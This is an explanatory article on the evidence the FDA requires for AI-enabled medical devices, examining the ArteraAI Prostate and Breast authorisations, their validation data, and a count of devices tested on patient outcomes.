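Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the FDA does not seem to want a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The law firm's main complaint is that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices, how much testing each level of risk requires, or how those levels correspond to the agency's existing device classes. Covington also notes that the FDA's earlier work on medical AI began with a discussion paper in 2019 and produced key guidance only years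 later.

The most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the answer because it sells regulatory and engineering services to device companies and had proposed the same trade to the FDA in 2024.

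The argument is somewhat persuasive for label-free models, because a new scanner or new ECG software can shift a model's latent representation, and a study that ended before launch cannot detect this. But patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and monitoring works only if someone records what happened to them. A wrong prediction of death within five years may take five years to discover. Meanwhile, companies might be tempted to offer signs that the model has learned real medicine, which would be a poor substitute for data on patient outcomes.

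### A device with features learned without labels

At least one authorised device uses image features learned without diagnosis labels. In July 2025 the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates the ten-year risk that prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of the body or kill the patient. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the software assesses features extracted from biopsy images "using self-supervised learning". This type of training, which includes contrastive and masked methods, does not require diagnosis labels.

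The next stage used labels. According to the FDA summary, the company, Artera, trained its model on patient outcomes from clinical trials and other studies, including 1,133 cases of distant spread and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. Medical knowledge also affects which slides the software analyses, because a pathologist first confirms the cancer and selects those with the highest Gleason score, a standard grade of how abnormal the tumour looks.

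The FDA relied on two kinds of study. The first tested whether the software gave repeatable results. Three US laboratories each scanned slides from 52 patients 5 times on different days. The overall standard deviation of a patient's raw score was between 0.3% and 6.1% of the average. The laboratories all used the same model of scanner, so the study provides little evidence about other models. The FDA approved a plan that lets Artera add scanners if each passes the same validation process.

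The second study applied the software to past records of 886 patients at three US sites and compared its risk categories with the patients' outcomes.

| Risk category | Patients | Cases of distant spread within ten years | Estimated ten-year risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 30 | 28.1% (19.4–37.5%) |
| Intermediate | 214 | 12 | 6.6% (3.6–10.8%) |
| Low | 528 | 13 | 3.3% (1.8–5.6%) |
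| All | 886 | 55 | 8.1% (6.1–10.4%) |

The estimated risk of spread was more than eight times as high in the software's high category as in its low one. Still, 13 of the 55 cases of spread occurred in the low category, because it contained most of the patients. The results for death were similar but less certain, since only 13 patients died of prostate cancer within ten years.

The published analyses compare the risk in each category with the average risk of all the patients. They do not show how much the software adds to the Gleason score and other information that doctors already have. Agreement with known features would not answer this question and could make it more pressing, because image features that closely followed the Gleason score would look medically sound but might give doctors little new information.

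The evidence was weakest for African American patients. Only 72 took part, and 6 had distant spread. Their estimated risk in the low category was 9.0% (confidence interval 1.3% to 26.3%), compared with 2.9% for other patients. The FDA described the categories as validated in both groups but warned that the number of African American patients was limited. Six cases are too few to establish that patients in the low category have the same risk in both groups.

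The FDA's assessment of benefits and risks does not discuss what the learned features represent. Artera may have given reviewers other material, but the published reasons rest on the two kinds of study, the instructions on the label and the expectation that doctors will also consider other information. In its order authorising the device, the FDA (2025) set conditions for all products of this type. Companies have to:

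- describe their data and train on cases representative of those the software will meet
- show that results are precise and reproducible
- test clinical performance on independent data from the intended patients, with separate results for relevant groups
- state on the label when the software may fail

None of these conditions requires a company to interpret the features or match them to known signs. They address problems that a match can miss, such as differences between hospitals and between patient groups.

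The order also created a route for similar products. According to its online database, the FDA (2026) cleared ArteraAI Breast, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will spread, in May 2026. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names ArteraAI Prostate as the existing device it was compared with. Like ArteraAI Prostate, the breast software uses self-supervised image features. It combines them with the patient's age, tumour size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes.

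Artera tested the breast software on two scanner models. Of 50 samples, 25 were usually in the low-risk category with one scanner and 26 with the other, so at least one sample changed category. The difference is small, but it could matter to a patient near the cut-off, and comparing features with textbook signs would not have revealed it.

### How often do companies test effects on patients?

Authorisation does not mean that a device has improved anyone's health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for registered trials and publications on every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

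| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, meaning researchers recorded what happened without assigning patients to care with or without the device. Many included small groups of similar patients. Lunde blames poor financial incentives for this, along with the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals and rules that let companies get clearance by comparing a product with an earlier one.

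Some of the other 1,323 devices may also have been tested. Companies often test software on past records, as Artera did, and such studies need not appear in a trial register. A search can also miss a trial that does not mention the product by name. Not every device needs a trial that tracks patients' survival. An accuracy study may be enough for software that only measures the size of a structure on a scan.

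But a trial can test whether patients do better when their doctors use the software, which accuracy studies cannot do. Artera's 886 patients had already received treatment, so its study could show whose cancer spread but not whether seeing the risk score would have led to better decisions.
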